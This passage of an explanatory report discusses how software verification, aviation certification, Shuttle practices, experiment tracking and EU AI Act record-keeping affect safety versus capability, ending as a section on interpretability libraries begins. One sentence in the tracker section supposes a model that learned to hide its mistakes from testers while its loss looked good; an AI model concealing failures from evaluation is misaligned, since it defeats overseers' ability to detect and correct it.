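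Fuzzing is a good way to test how well a formal proof prevents bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate random, valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

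One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unverified parts. In about six years of computing time, it found none in the verified middle stages, although it found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler. It also revealed that the formal description of a processor's instructions had left out a limit on the size of a number. The proof had worked, but it depended on its specification and assumptions being correct.

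Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. In 2009 Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware). Designing and writing the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 person-years, and developing the proof and its tools took about 20. Earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects, and the proof work found another 144. The researchers assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct, and the proof did not cover the code that starts the kernel.

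At the same effort per line, verifying the F-22's software, which is 1.7 million lines by one count, would take about 3,900 person-years. AI should reduce this greatly, because AI systems can now write long proofs that pass a checker. Engineers don't have to trust the AI, since a correct checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream for this reason, and that writing the specification would become the hard part.

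The seL4 project gives a rough idea of how much human work AI could save. About nine of its 20 person-years went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof itself. If AI did nine tenths of the proof work, about one person-year would remain for people, half of what it took to write the kernel. This saving is hypothetical, and people would still have to check that the specification describes what they want.

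### Whether only the easy errors disappear

Better methods could remove many harmless defects while leaving the dangerous ones. Something like this seems to have happened at Hewlett-Packard. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter report in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* that the company cut its defect density sixfold in nine years, but its critical and serious errors only 2.5-fold. The second figure may be a total, though, and not a density. If it is, and Hewlett-Packard's code grew 2.4-fold over the same period, its density of severe errors also fell sixfold.

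Harter and colleagues tested the worry with 7,545 defects from one software firm. Over 20 years the firm had written 7.7 million lines for a customer's inventory system, while rising from the lowest to the highest level of the Capability Maturity Model. This five-level scale rates how consistently an organisation plans, reviews, measures and improves its work. The researchers estimated the chance that a defect was severe, meaning that it crashed the system or stopped an important function. These are their estimates for defects found during development:

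| Type of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

At this firm, severe defects became a smaller share of the total, the opposite of what was feared. The effect was stronger for the 1,355 defects found in use. Around the average, one more process level lowered the chance that a defect was severe by about 14 percentage points for defects found in use, and by about 3 points for those found during development. But when the requirements were unclear, a better process made little difference to the severity of defects found during development.

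The study covers one firm, and other things may have changed over the 20 years. The firm's contract required it to repair severe defects quickly, which gave it a reason to classify them as minor, although the customer reviewed the classifications. More importantly, the researchers measured the firm's whole process, including its reviews of requirements and designs. They cite earlier work in which the worst errors generally came from requirements, which fuzzers and analysers don't normally check. The result is good evidence that better methods can remove more than the easy errors, but weak evidence about any particular tool.

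The worry seems less serious for security. Attackers can exploit many of the memory errors that fuzzers find, and memory-safe languages prevent many of the same errors. Zoncolan caught hundreds of severe problems at Facebook.

### How teams spend the savings

Fuzzing and formal proof are useful almost entirely for finding or preventing defects. A fuzzer runs in the background and adds no functions to a program. A proof can slow new work down. The seL4 team took several months to design and write several large features, then one and a half to two person-years to verify the kernel again. At Intel, however, proofs replaced tests that the company would otherwise have had to run.

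Static analysis during code review affects output more because it catches errors early. In an early account of Infer, Facebook said it valued the tool partly because it "helps us keep moving fast on mobile".

Facebook also used one of Infer's checks when it changed the News Feed in its Android app to use several threads at once. The change would make scrolling smoother but could introduce data races, errors in which one thread changes a value while another is using it. It affected hundreds of components, and one engineer said it "would not have been tenable" without Infer. Developers fixed more than 2,500 possible races in the year to March 2018, and Facebook observed almost none that the tool had missed. Infer made the new design much safer, but the old design could not have had those races at all, so Facebook had used part of the gain in safety to make the app faster.

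Any team can choose how to use the time that a tool saves. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours finding 100 defects, and an analyser can find 60 of them in almost no time. The team can use the 600 hours saved to look for harder defects, or it can move the testers to new functions. Unless a customer or regulator demands a higher standard, as in aviation, many teams will probably choose new functions, and defects in the added code will offset some of the gain in safety.

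## Aircraft and Space Shuttle software

Companies that write software for airliners have less freedom to use the effort a tool saves to add new functions, because a regulator has to approve the aircraft before it can carry passengers. NASA was a similarly demanding customer for the Space Shuttle's programmers. If outside requirements can lead developers to use better tools to improve safety, the effect should be visible in these two fields.

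### Levels, objectives and the one-in-a-billion target

Most companies get approval for aircraft software by following DO-178B, a set of guidelines from 1992, or DO-178C, which updated it in 2012. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function stopped working or did the wrong thing (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The worst outcome determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. The DO-178C figures below come from Rushby's *Explaining Software Certification*.

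| Level | Worst result of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives, DO-178B | Objectives, DO-178C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Catastrophic: no safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 | 26 |
| E | No effect | – | – | – |

A typical objective is to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For some objectives, the people checking the work must be independent of the developers.

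The one-in-a-billion target comes from rough arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet then flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose the aircraft. To expect no more than about one loss in the life of the fleet, engineers have to keep the rate of each kind of failure below one per billion hours.

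The Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours by the time of Rushby's later work, without a catastrophic software failure. But if 100 kinds of failure had each occurred at the maximum rate the target allows, the fleet would have had ten catastrophes. Because the target applies to each kind of failure separately, the number of accidents allowed grows with both the hours flown and the number of critical functions.

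Nobody can confirm by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. The DO-178B objectives are about whether the code is correct, which has no obvious connection to a failure rate. Rushby connects the two by arguing that more checking raises the chance that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If that chance is 99 percent, and software with dangerous faults causes a crash on one flight in 100,000, the fleet has a 99.9 percent chance of completing its first 10,000 flights without a crash and a 99 percent chance of completing ten million.

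### Testing each condition separately

One objective applies only to level A and requires tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that MC/DC is meant to measure when testers have tested enough.

Suppose an aircraft should deploy reverse thrust, which slows it after landing, only if it is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. These two conditions form one decision. The last column shows what happens if the programmer types "or" instead of "and".

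| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Correct result | Result with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | deploy | deploy |
| 2 | no | yes | do nothing | deploy |
| 3 | yes | no | do nothing | deploy |
| 4 | no | no | do nothing | do nothing |

Across tests 1 and 4, each condition is true once and false once, and so is the decision. That satisfies a weaker standard called condition/decision coverage, but the faulty program passes both tests. MC/DC also requires testers to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for being on the ground, and tests 1 and 3 show it for the lever. The faulty program fails test 2 because it deploys reverse thrust in the air.

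MC/DC doesn't require test 4, which saves only one test here but many more in larger decisions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations of values, and testers can often achieve MC/DC by testing 11 of them.

The testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests cover. If some code remains untested, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. Rushby thinks this check may be as useful as the testing itself, because it forces engineers to write detailed requirements.

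In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to about 6,000 lines of software for pointing a scientific satellite. They first tested whether the software did what it was supposed to do, then added tests until they achieved MC/DC. Most of the code the first tests missed handled errors, such as a broken sensor. The added tests revealed important errors that the first tests could not have found, including some that condition/decision coverage would have missed. The added tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time.

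That is good evidence that MC/DC can improve safety at the expense of output, though it comes from one small program. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) describes contrary evidence from a study of software for the C-130J military transport, which found no significant difference between levels A and B in the rate of anomalies that static analysis detected. But static analysis may not detect the kinds of error that MC/DC finds, and the two levels cover different functions, so the result doesn't show that the extra testing is useless.

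### When a tool replaces a check

A tool can make software less safe if engineers trust it too much. Suppose a program has 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90, and testers catch nine of the remaining ten, so one error is left. Adding an analyser as a third check can only help. But if the company replaces the testers with the analyser, and the analyser skips some files without warning and so catches only half of the ten errors, five are left.

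A company that wants to use a tool in place of a required check has to show the tool is reliable enough, a process called tool qualification. DO-178B distinguishes development tools, which can put an error into the software, from verification tools, which can fail to find one. The requirements for development tools are much stricter. Compilers are usually unqualified, which is one reason engineers have to test the compiled program so thoroughly. With a qualified compiler, they might be able to analyse the source code instead.

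DO-178C added an intermediate class for verification tools that a company uses to justify dropping some other check. A better tool can therefore save a company money, but the company first has to pay for evidence that the tool works.

### The Shuttle's tools

The Shuttle was too unstable to ascend or descend without active control, and its computers issued the control commands. Four of them ran identical copies of the primary flight software, and a fifth ran a backup written by another company. The primary software had about 420,000 lines of code, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Another 1.4 million lines supported it, including simulators and programs for building and testing the flight code. About 275 people worked on the whole system.

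The support software had to be as good as the flight software, because a faulty simulator could hide an error and a faulty build program could introduce one. NASA had six to nine months between delivery and flight to test the complete system and train the crew.

*Space Shuttle GPCF* (Ogletree, 2001) reports that the primary software had averaged fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand modified lines over the previous five years. This matches Holzmann's best estimated rate for great development processes, but covers only changes to a mature program. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that when Challenger was lost in 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the primary software had over 300 errors that engineers would find over the next 25 years. That is about 0.7 per thousand lines in the whole program.

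NASA estimated the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 by the end of the programme, although the first figure also required the ejection seats to fail. Over the same period, the estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle from any cause fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90. Software accounted for about 2 percent of the estimated risk at both times, so it had become safer at about the same pace as everything else.

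### People, audits and slow change

The tools were only part of the reason for the low defect rate. The contractor, IBM, found about 80 percent of errors before it built each new version and 98 percent before release, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). In much of the early work, people read requirements, designs and code. The group that checked the software was almost as large as the group that wrote it, and assumed that everything it received was untested.

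After finding an error, the team followed four steps:

1. Remove the error.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Correct the weakness in the process that had let it through.
4. Search the rest of the software for similar errors.

In 1981, Shuttle astronauts were practising an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when all four of its primary computers froze. Two engines had failed about a second apart, and the second failure restarted a routine before it had finished. The routine used an invalid number to decide what to do next, and the computers jumped to unrelated code. IBM then searched the program for other routines that could fail if interrupted. It missed one that could have left the Shuttle's control jets without fuel, and engineers did not find that error until 1986.

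Orr describes seven potentially fatal errors that engineers found after the first flight in software that had already been used for a flight or launch attempt. Simulators and tests exposed three, and people found another three by reading code or working on a change. Engineers were worried about the timing of two commands, and a hardware test confirmed the seventh error. In this small sample, tools and careful reading were about equally useful.

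More computing power did help. Before the first flight, Orr had three hours of test time each weekend for a test that took 18 hours, so one run took six or seven weeks. By 1991 the team had upgraded its computers and could run six tests with three linked computers at once, up from one.

From 1988, NASA also hired an outside company to check the software. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, found that nine errors of the most serious kind had flown before then and only one afterwards. The later error was in code that never ran. The outside checks cost about 3 percent of the software budget. They probably contributed to the drop, but NASA had also ordered a large search for errors after Challenger, and engineers had had less time to discover errors in the newer versions.

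The outside company's experience also shows how a good tool's findings can go partly unused. The company built a program that found over 3,400 places where the software mixed numbers of different precision, which can cause rounding errors. To save money, NASA limited the detailed follow-up to safety-critical functions. In 1992, a rounding error of this kind prevented the software from computing a crucial result during the Shuttle Endeavour's rendezvous with a satellite. The National Research Council thought a full follow-up might well have found the problem.

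The slow pace of change may have mattered as much as any check. Each release took about three years, and Ogletree reports that it usually changed only 2 to 3 percent of the code. When the team added a large new function for controlling payloads, the software was two months late and had more errors than expected when it reached the testers. By a standard measure, one new module was three times as complex as any existing one. The team had the same tools and procedures as before, so the low defect rate evidently also depended on keeping changes small.

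The National Research Council put the total cost of this process at well over $100 million a year, or more than $240 for each line of flight code. Few commercial customers would pay that much for software that changes so slowly.

### Correct code with the wrong requirements

In 2011 Rushby wrote that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. He credited DO-178B as well as the industry's thorough accident investigations, the similarity of passenger aircraft to one another and the slow pace of change. A few experienced companies also did most of the work, and aircraft makers supervised them closely. He worried that outsourcing would weaken these safeguards.

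He also doubted that the software met its reliability target. Several serious incidents involved software that had flown far fewer than a billion hours. From these he estimated that recent software might fail at least once every 10 million hours, which is at least a hundred times the target rate for level A.

The record also depends on what counts as a software error. Essentially all the flight software failures Rushby knew of came from bad requirements. In 2005, for example, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because some tanks had run low on fuel. Both of its fuel computers had faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send commands, and kept the backups off because it had not classed both computers as failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

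An Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993, and two people died. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main legs of the landing gear were carrying enough weight. The aircraft landed on a wet runway and touched down on one leg first, so reverse thrust came late. Daniels cites this as a case in which the software followed requirements that were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. The program could have passed all the MC/DC tests in the earlier example, because the mistake was in the definition of "on the ground".

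### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down.

In their 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repair had left one of the aircraft's two airflow sensors reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone and kept pushing the nose down after the pilots corrected it. In their 2022 final report on the second crash, Ethiopia's investigators also blamed repeated MCAS commands after a false sensor reading, though US and French investigators thought the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions.

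MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so the main failure was in the requirements and the safety assessment behind them. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly, but its simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

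US rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had classified the hazard as catastrophic. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Better tests of the MCAS code would only have confirmed that it pushed the nose down when its sensor gave a high reading.

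One part of the software did violate its requirements. Boeing had specified a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and postponed the fix. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor because the warning could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after an earlier flight.

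### A new function that prevents crashes

New software functions can also prevent far more deaths than their defects cause. Crashes in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into mountains or the ground used to cause half of all aviation deaths. Older warning systems measured the height above the ground directly below, so they could warn pilots too late if a steep mountain lay ahead. Enhanced ground-proximity warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so they can warn pilots sooner. Rushby calls them the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety and says they have largely eliminated such crashes.

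If these crashes cause 50 of every 100 deaths and the new system prevents nine tenths of them, deaths fall from 100 to 55. Defects in the system would have to cause another 45 deaths to cancel the benefit. As with the Mars orbiter's fault recovery, the new capability is itself the safety gain, so treating it only as output would make D misleading.

Warning systems can fail too. Investigators attributed the 1997 crash of a Korean Air flight in Guam partly to incorrect settings in a ground database, which had disabled most of a system that should have warned air traffic controllers that the aircraft was too low.

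### Whether regulation sets a floor

On one view, better tools improve safety under regulation because companies must meet demanding objectives whatever their other goals. On another, regulation sets a minimum, and companies use any gains beyond it to cut costs and add functions.

MC/DC supports the first view. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers said that MC/DC was difficult and its cost exorbitant. Many of them would presumably do less of it given the choice, so regulation has probably produced some safety that the market would not have.

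The use of formal proof in aviation fits the second view better. Rushby reports that companies using formal methods want credit for them so that they can do less of the testing that DO-178B requires. This is reasonable if a proof is at least as good as the tests it replaces, but the companies are then using the gain to cut costs. Daniels warns that people trying to save money may drop a DO-178B objective that matters, because nobody knows which objectives make the standard work.

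Regulation also does little to limit the amount of software. Rushby cites a historical trend of flight software doubling in size every two years. At a constant defect density, that would mean 32 times as many defects after a decade. However, Daniels wrote in 2014, when over 22,000 certified jets were in service, that no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because of a software failure. Either defects per line fell or pilots and backup systems prevented the worst results, and there are no public data to show which.

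The 737 MAX shows how a company can use software to meet minimum safety requirements on paper. Boeing needed the MCAS software partly to satisfy rules on how an aircraft handles near a stall, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training. According to the House committee, it had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition.

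The Shuttle software team had no competitors, but it also used some of its efficiency gains to do more work. In Spector and Gifford's *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, a manager describes how the team prepared for more frequent missions after the first flight: "We reduced our testing, increased our development activity, and began to automate." *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (Orr, 2010) gives both quality and productivity as reasons for automation. In 1992 NASA planned to save $3.2 million a year by ending outside checks of the software, and it kept them only after the National Research Council objected.

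On balance, the second view explains more of what happens to new gains, but the first is right that the minimum is worth having. Daniels proposed an experiment that would help measure the minimum's value. One team would check an existing program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. Another would check it to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A. Counting the defects found at each step would show how much the extra work helps, at least in removing defects from finished code.

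### Medical devices

Rushby suspects that certification works less well for medical devices. They range from infusion pumps to radiation machines, so a single detailed standard is harder to write for them than for airliners. Many reach the US market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

The US Food and Drug Administration attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, according to its 2002 guidance on software validation. In 192 of those, or 79 percent, a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect. The Shuttle team guarded against such defects by testing all changed code as if it had never been tested. But recall data don't show how many devices were in use or how many changes went well, so we cannot use them to estimate how much safer medical software would be under aviation's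 rules.

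## Experiment tracking and shared training software

Experiment tracking automatically records the settings, code, data and results of each training run, so that a machine learning researcher can tell later how each version of a model came about. A researcher may train dozens of versions in a week and throw nearly all of them away, whereas a new release of the Space Shuttle's software usually changed only a few percent of the code. The closest older counterpart to experiment tracking is continuous integration, in which a test either passes or fails. A training run usually produces a model that works to some extent, so somebody has to judge whether it is better than the last one.

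### Six runs in a tracker

Suppose a researcher is training a small language model to answer questions about medicines. She doesn't know the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. She tries three rates and trains the model twice at each, with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. Each run goes like this:

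1. Before training starts, the tracker stores the version of the code, the version of the data, the learning rate and the seed.
2. During training, her program sends the tracker the loss every few steps. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The tracker plots it as a curve.
3. Every thousand steps, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the model at that point.
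4. At the end, the program tests the model on new text and on 200 dangerous requests, and the tracker stores the scores.

| Run | Learning rate | Seed | Loss on new text | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1 | 2.31 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 2 | 2.33 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 1 | 2.12 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 2 | 2.15 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 1 | 2.09 | 14% |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 2 | 2.58 | 15% |

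Run 5 has the lowest loss, but run 6 used the same learning rate and has the highest loss. In run 6, the loss jumps after step 1,200 and never recovers. That learning rate, the highest she tried, is probably unstable, and run 5 was probably lucky. A sensible next step is to try 0.00002 and 0.00005 with more seeds. She should also check that all six runs used the same code. If a colleague changed the data-cleaning script after run 4, the difference between runs 4 and 5 may have nothing to do with the learning rate.

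Run 5 also answers 14 percent of the dangerous requests. If she had left out that test, run 5 would look like the best model so far. A tracker helps people improve whatever they choose to measure, and everyone who trains a language model measures loss.

Something similar happened when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, trained a model called SmolLM3. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a "subtle tensor parallelism bug". Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several processors. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), each processor should have had its own random seed, but they all had the same one. After a trillion tokens (pieces of text), the model was doing worse than expected, and the team had to start again. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* adds that the team noticed only because they were comparing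 the model's progress so closely. A measure of capability exposed the defect because it made the model less capable, but if a model had learned to hide its mistakes from testers, its loss curve might have looked good.

### The same code for both teams

Most of the work in a training run happens in general libraries. Leaving out some setup, this program trains a published model on new data:

```python
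model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("allenai/OLMo-2-0425-1B")
for batch in data:
    loss = model(**batch, labels=batch["input_ids"]).loss
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The first line uses Transformers, Hugging Face's library, to download and assemble the model. The program then takes a batch of text and calculates the loss. The next three lines use PyTorch, the library Transformers runs on. PyTorch calculates how a small change in each of the model's billion or so parameters would affect the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and clears the results before the next batch. It also runs these calculations on graphics processors. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) describes a library for teaching and research that is built on PyTorch, and credits Transformers with giving people broad access to pretrained models.

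A safety team can run this program on examples of a model refusing to help with poisonings, and a capability team can run it on harder mathematics problems, changing only the data.

Larger models need extra software that divides the work among many processors. *SwaFlow* (2026) used torchtitan for this, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used a modified version of Megatron-LM. A safety team that studies small or finished models can often do without this software, so it probably favors capability research more than PyTorch or Transformers does.

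### Who uses trackers

The best survey is by Idowu, Osman and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning experiment management tools*. They recruited 81 people at an industry conference, on GitHub and through a freelancing site. Of those who had run machine learning experiments, 69 percent used specialised tools, and most of them used more than one. They named TensorBoard most often, and MLflow and Weights & Biases were also common. Among people without such tools, 44 percent used Git, the standard system for storing versions of code, and 35 percent relied on file and folder names. The sample is small, and only about 1 percent of the people invited through GitHub replied, so the true share of users could be quite different.

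Some developers also document their own use of these tools. *OLMo* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, released every measurement its developers had logged to Weights & Biases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI had used the tracker Neptune for more than a year when it agreed to buy its maker. There seems to be no comparable count of which tools alignment teams use.

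### Better answers, but no measured gain in speed

Idowu, Osman and colleagues (2022) wrote that there was no hard evidence on how well trackers worked. They then ran a controlled experiment with 15 software engineering students, which they published with the survey. Each student trained simple prediction models with Neptune, with a tool called DVC, and with no tracker. Neptune records results through commands in the program and displays them on a web page, while DVC uses typed commands. The students then answered ten factual questions about their runs. The last column below is estimated from the other two.

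| Method | Questions attempted | Wrong answers among those attempted | Correct answers out of ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neptune | 98% | 7% | about 9 |
| DVC | 96% | 29% | about 7 |
| No tracker | 84% | 48% | about 4 |

The error rate was significantly lower with Neptune than with DVC or no tracker, but the difference between DVC and no tracker was not statistically significant. So the experiment shows that a good tracker can help people remember correctly what they did, but not that every tracker does. Without a tracker, professionals with established habits might do better than students, but they may also have hundreds of runs to keep apart.

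We cannot tell from the experiment whether trackers save time. Students spent an average of 1.62 hours on the tasks with Neptune and 1.33 with no tracker, but only six of the 15 finished every task without one, so the times are not comparable. In the survey, 76 percent of tool users agreed that the tools made them more efficient, and 48 percent agreed that the tools improved their models' performance. METR's trial of coding assistants is a reason to be wary of such self-reports. Nobody seems to have compared research teams before and after they adopted a tracker, as Vasilescu and colleagues did for continuous integration, so we cannot calculate D.

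The evidence on reproducibility is not much better. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) searched the code published with a decade of papers from ICML, a leading conference, for tests and lists of required software. These files should make an experiment easier to repeat, but the search does not show whether anyone could repeat one. The search also covered the code as it stood in 2025, which may differ from what the researchers first published.

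A tracker's records may not be enough to repeat a run, either. *MLXP* (2024) notes that popular trackers such as MLflow typically don't help researchers submit jobs to a shared computing cluster, which is often part of repeating an experiment. Records can also be lost. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reports that the program that wrote the project's measurements truncated its files whenever training resumed. The full curve of measurements survived only because it had also appeared in the program's text output.

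### From a failure back to the data

Suppose a model already in use tells somebody to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. If the company kept good records, its engineers can investigate as follows:

1. The system's log shows which version of the model gave the answer.
2. The tracker shows which run produced that version, with its code, data and settings.
3. The engineers ask the run's checkpoints the same question. With 500 checkpoints, they can find the first one that gives the wrong dose in about nine tests, by repeatedly halving the range. This assumes that the error stayed once it had appeared.
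4. They look up what the model was learning from just before that checkpoint, and find a batch of forum posts with wrong doses.
5. They train again without those posts to see whether the error disappears.

The last step matters because the model may have learned the error gradually from much earlier data. Few companies let outsiders investigate in this way, but OLMo's developers released more than 500 checkpoints and tools that show which data the model saw at each training step. *SwaFlow* provides the settings of every run in the paper and a way to regenerate the data used at any training step.

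Retraining a model rarely reproduces it exactly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) therefore offers three levels of reproduction. Anyone can recalculate its statistics from the saved results in minutes. With a graphics processor, they can also retest the saved models. Retraining takes at least 11 hours per model, and the results differ slightly between devices. This makes a saved checkpoint much better evidence of a rare failure than a record of the training settings.

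### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to keep records of how they built a system and of what it does in use. These are the duties closest to experiment tracking:

| Article | Who has to comply | What the records cover | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design choices, computing resources, origin of the data, signed and dated test reports | December 2027 or August 2028 |
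| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events while the system runs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Training process, data, computing resources, training time, energy use, test results | August 2025 |

The amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets new dates for high-risk systems. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the July 2026 amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Under *Article 113*, those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to fine providers took effect a year later.

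A tracker already holds some of what the law requires, such as the settings and the training time. But the European Commission's *Annex IV*, for high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, for general-purpose models, also require the reasons for the main design choices, which a tracker holds only if somebody wrote them down.

The logs described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* record a system in use, not its training. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends combining them with experiment tracking, so that a company can trace a dangerous situation back to the training data. It also says that organisations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. Even complete logs may miss the cause of an accident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion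 about who was responsible for doing or checking something, which a list of inputs and outputs doesn't show.

These rules won't let the public see a laboratory's experiments. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers show the technical documentation to regulators on request and publish only a summary of the training content. Most open-source models don't need this documentation unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so a company probably doesn't have to document an experimental model it never releases. If such a model behaves dangerously, regulators may never see the record.

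### Large laboratories and small teams

The first argument that trackers favour capability research is that they save more time for teams that do more runs. Testing every combination of five settings with four values each takes 1,024 runs. If a tracker saves five minutes per run, a laboratory that can afford all of them saves 85 hours, while a safety team that can afford 30 runs saves two and a half hours. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Neptune let its researchers compare thousands of runs and would "help us move faster".

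But D compares proportional gains, and five minutes per run may be the same share of the work for both teams. Small teams do gain proportionally more from not having to build the basic software themselves. If building training and tracking software would take one engineer four months, that is 11 percent of a year's work for a team of three and about 0.1 percent for a laboratory of 300. This advantage comes from team size rather than from working on safety, so small start-ups trying to build more capable models get it too.

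Small teams save even more when they use other people's training runs. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined 20 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the last taken after about 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 4.2 × 10^23 here. One processor doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 33 years, which would cost nearly $600,000 at $2 an hour. Few small teams could pay for such runs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) likewise used published checkpoints to study how models change during training. However, a capability team can also take a published checkpoint and continue training it, which *SwaFlow* explicitly supports.

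Trackers and general libraries probably have a D close to zero, since they help with almost any research that involves training models. Published checkpoints may do somewhat more for safety, because independent safety teams, unlike large laboratories, usually can't train their own models.

Small teams also have less control over the tools they get from others. OpenAI planned to keep Neptune, the tool that did best in the students' experiment, for itself. Ultralytics' *Experiment Tracking with Neptune* warned users that the hosted service would close after 4 March 2026. Trainy's *Pluto*, an advertisement for a rival tracker, describes customers panicking about losing years of experiment history. A team that runs MLflow on its own computers can keep its records no matter who buys the vendor, but it has to maintain the software itself.

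## Interpretability libraries

An interpretability library is software for reading and changing a model's internal calculations while it runs. Researchers can use one to find out, for example, which part of a model supplies a name, or whether a model treats a conversation as a test. An experiment tracker can record how often a model answers dangerous requests, but not what happens inside the model when it does.

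### Activations and hooks

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. It passes the lists through 12 layers, and each layer adds its results to them. The numbers it calculates for a particular text are called activations. The model's parameters stay the same after training, but its activations change with every input.

Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, 144 in all, which copy information from one token's position to another. The rest of the layer then processes the information at each position separately.

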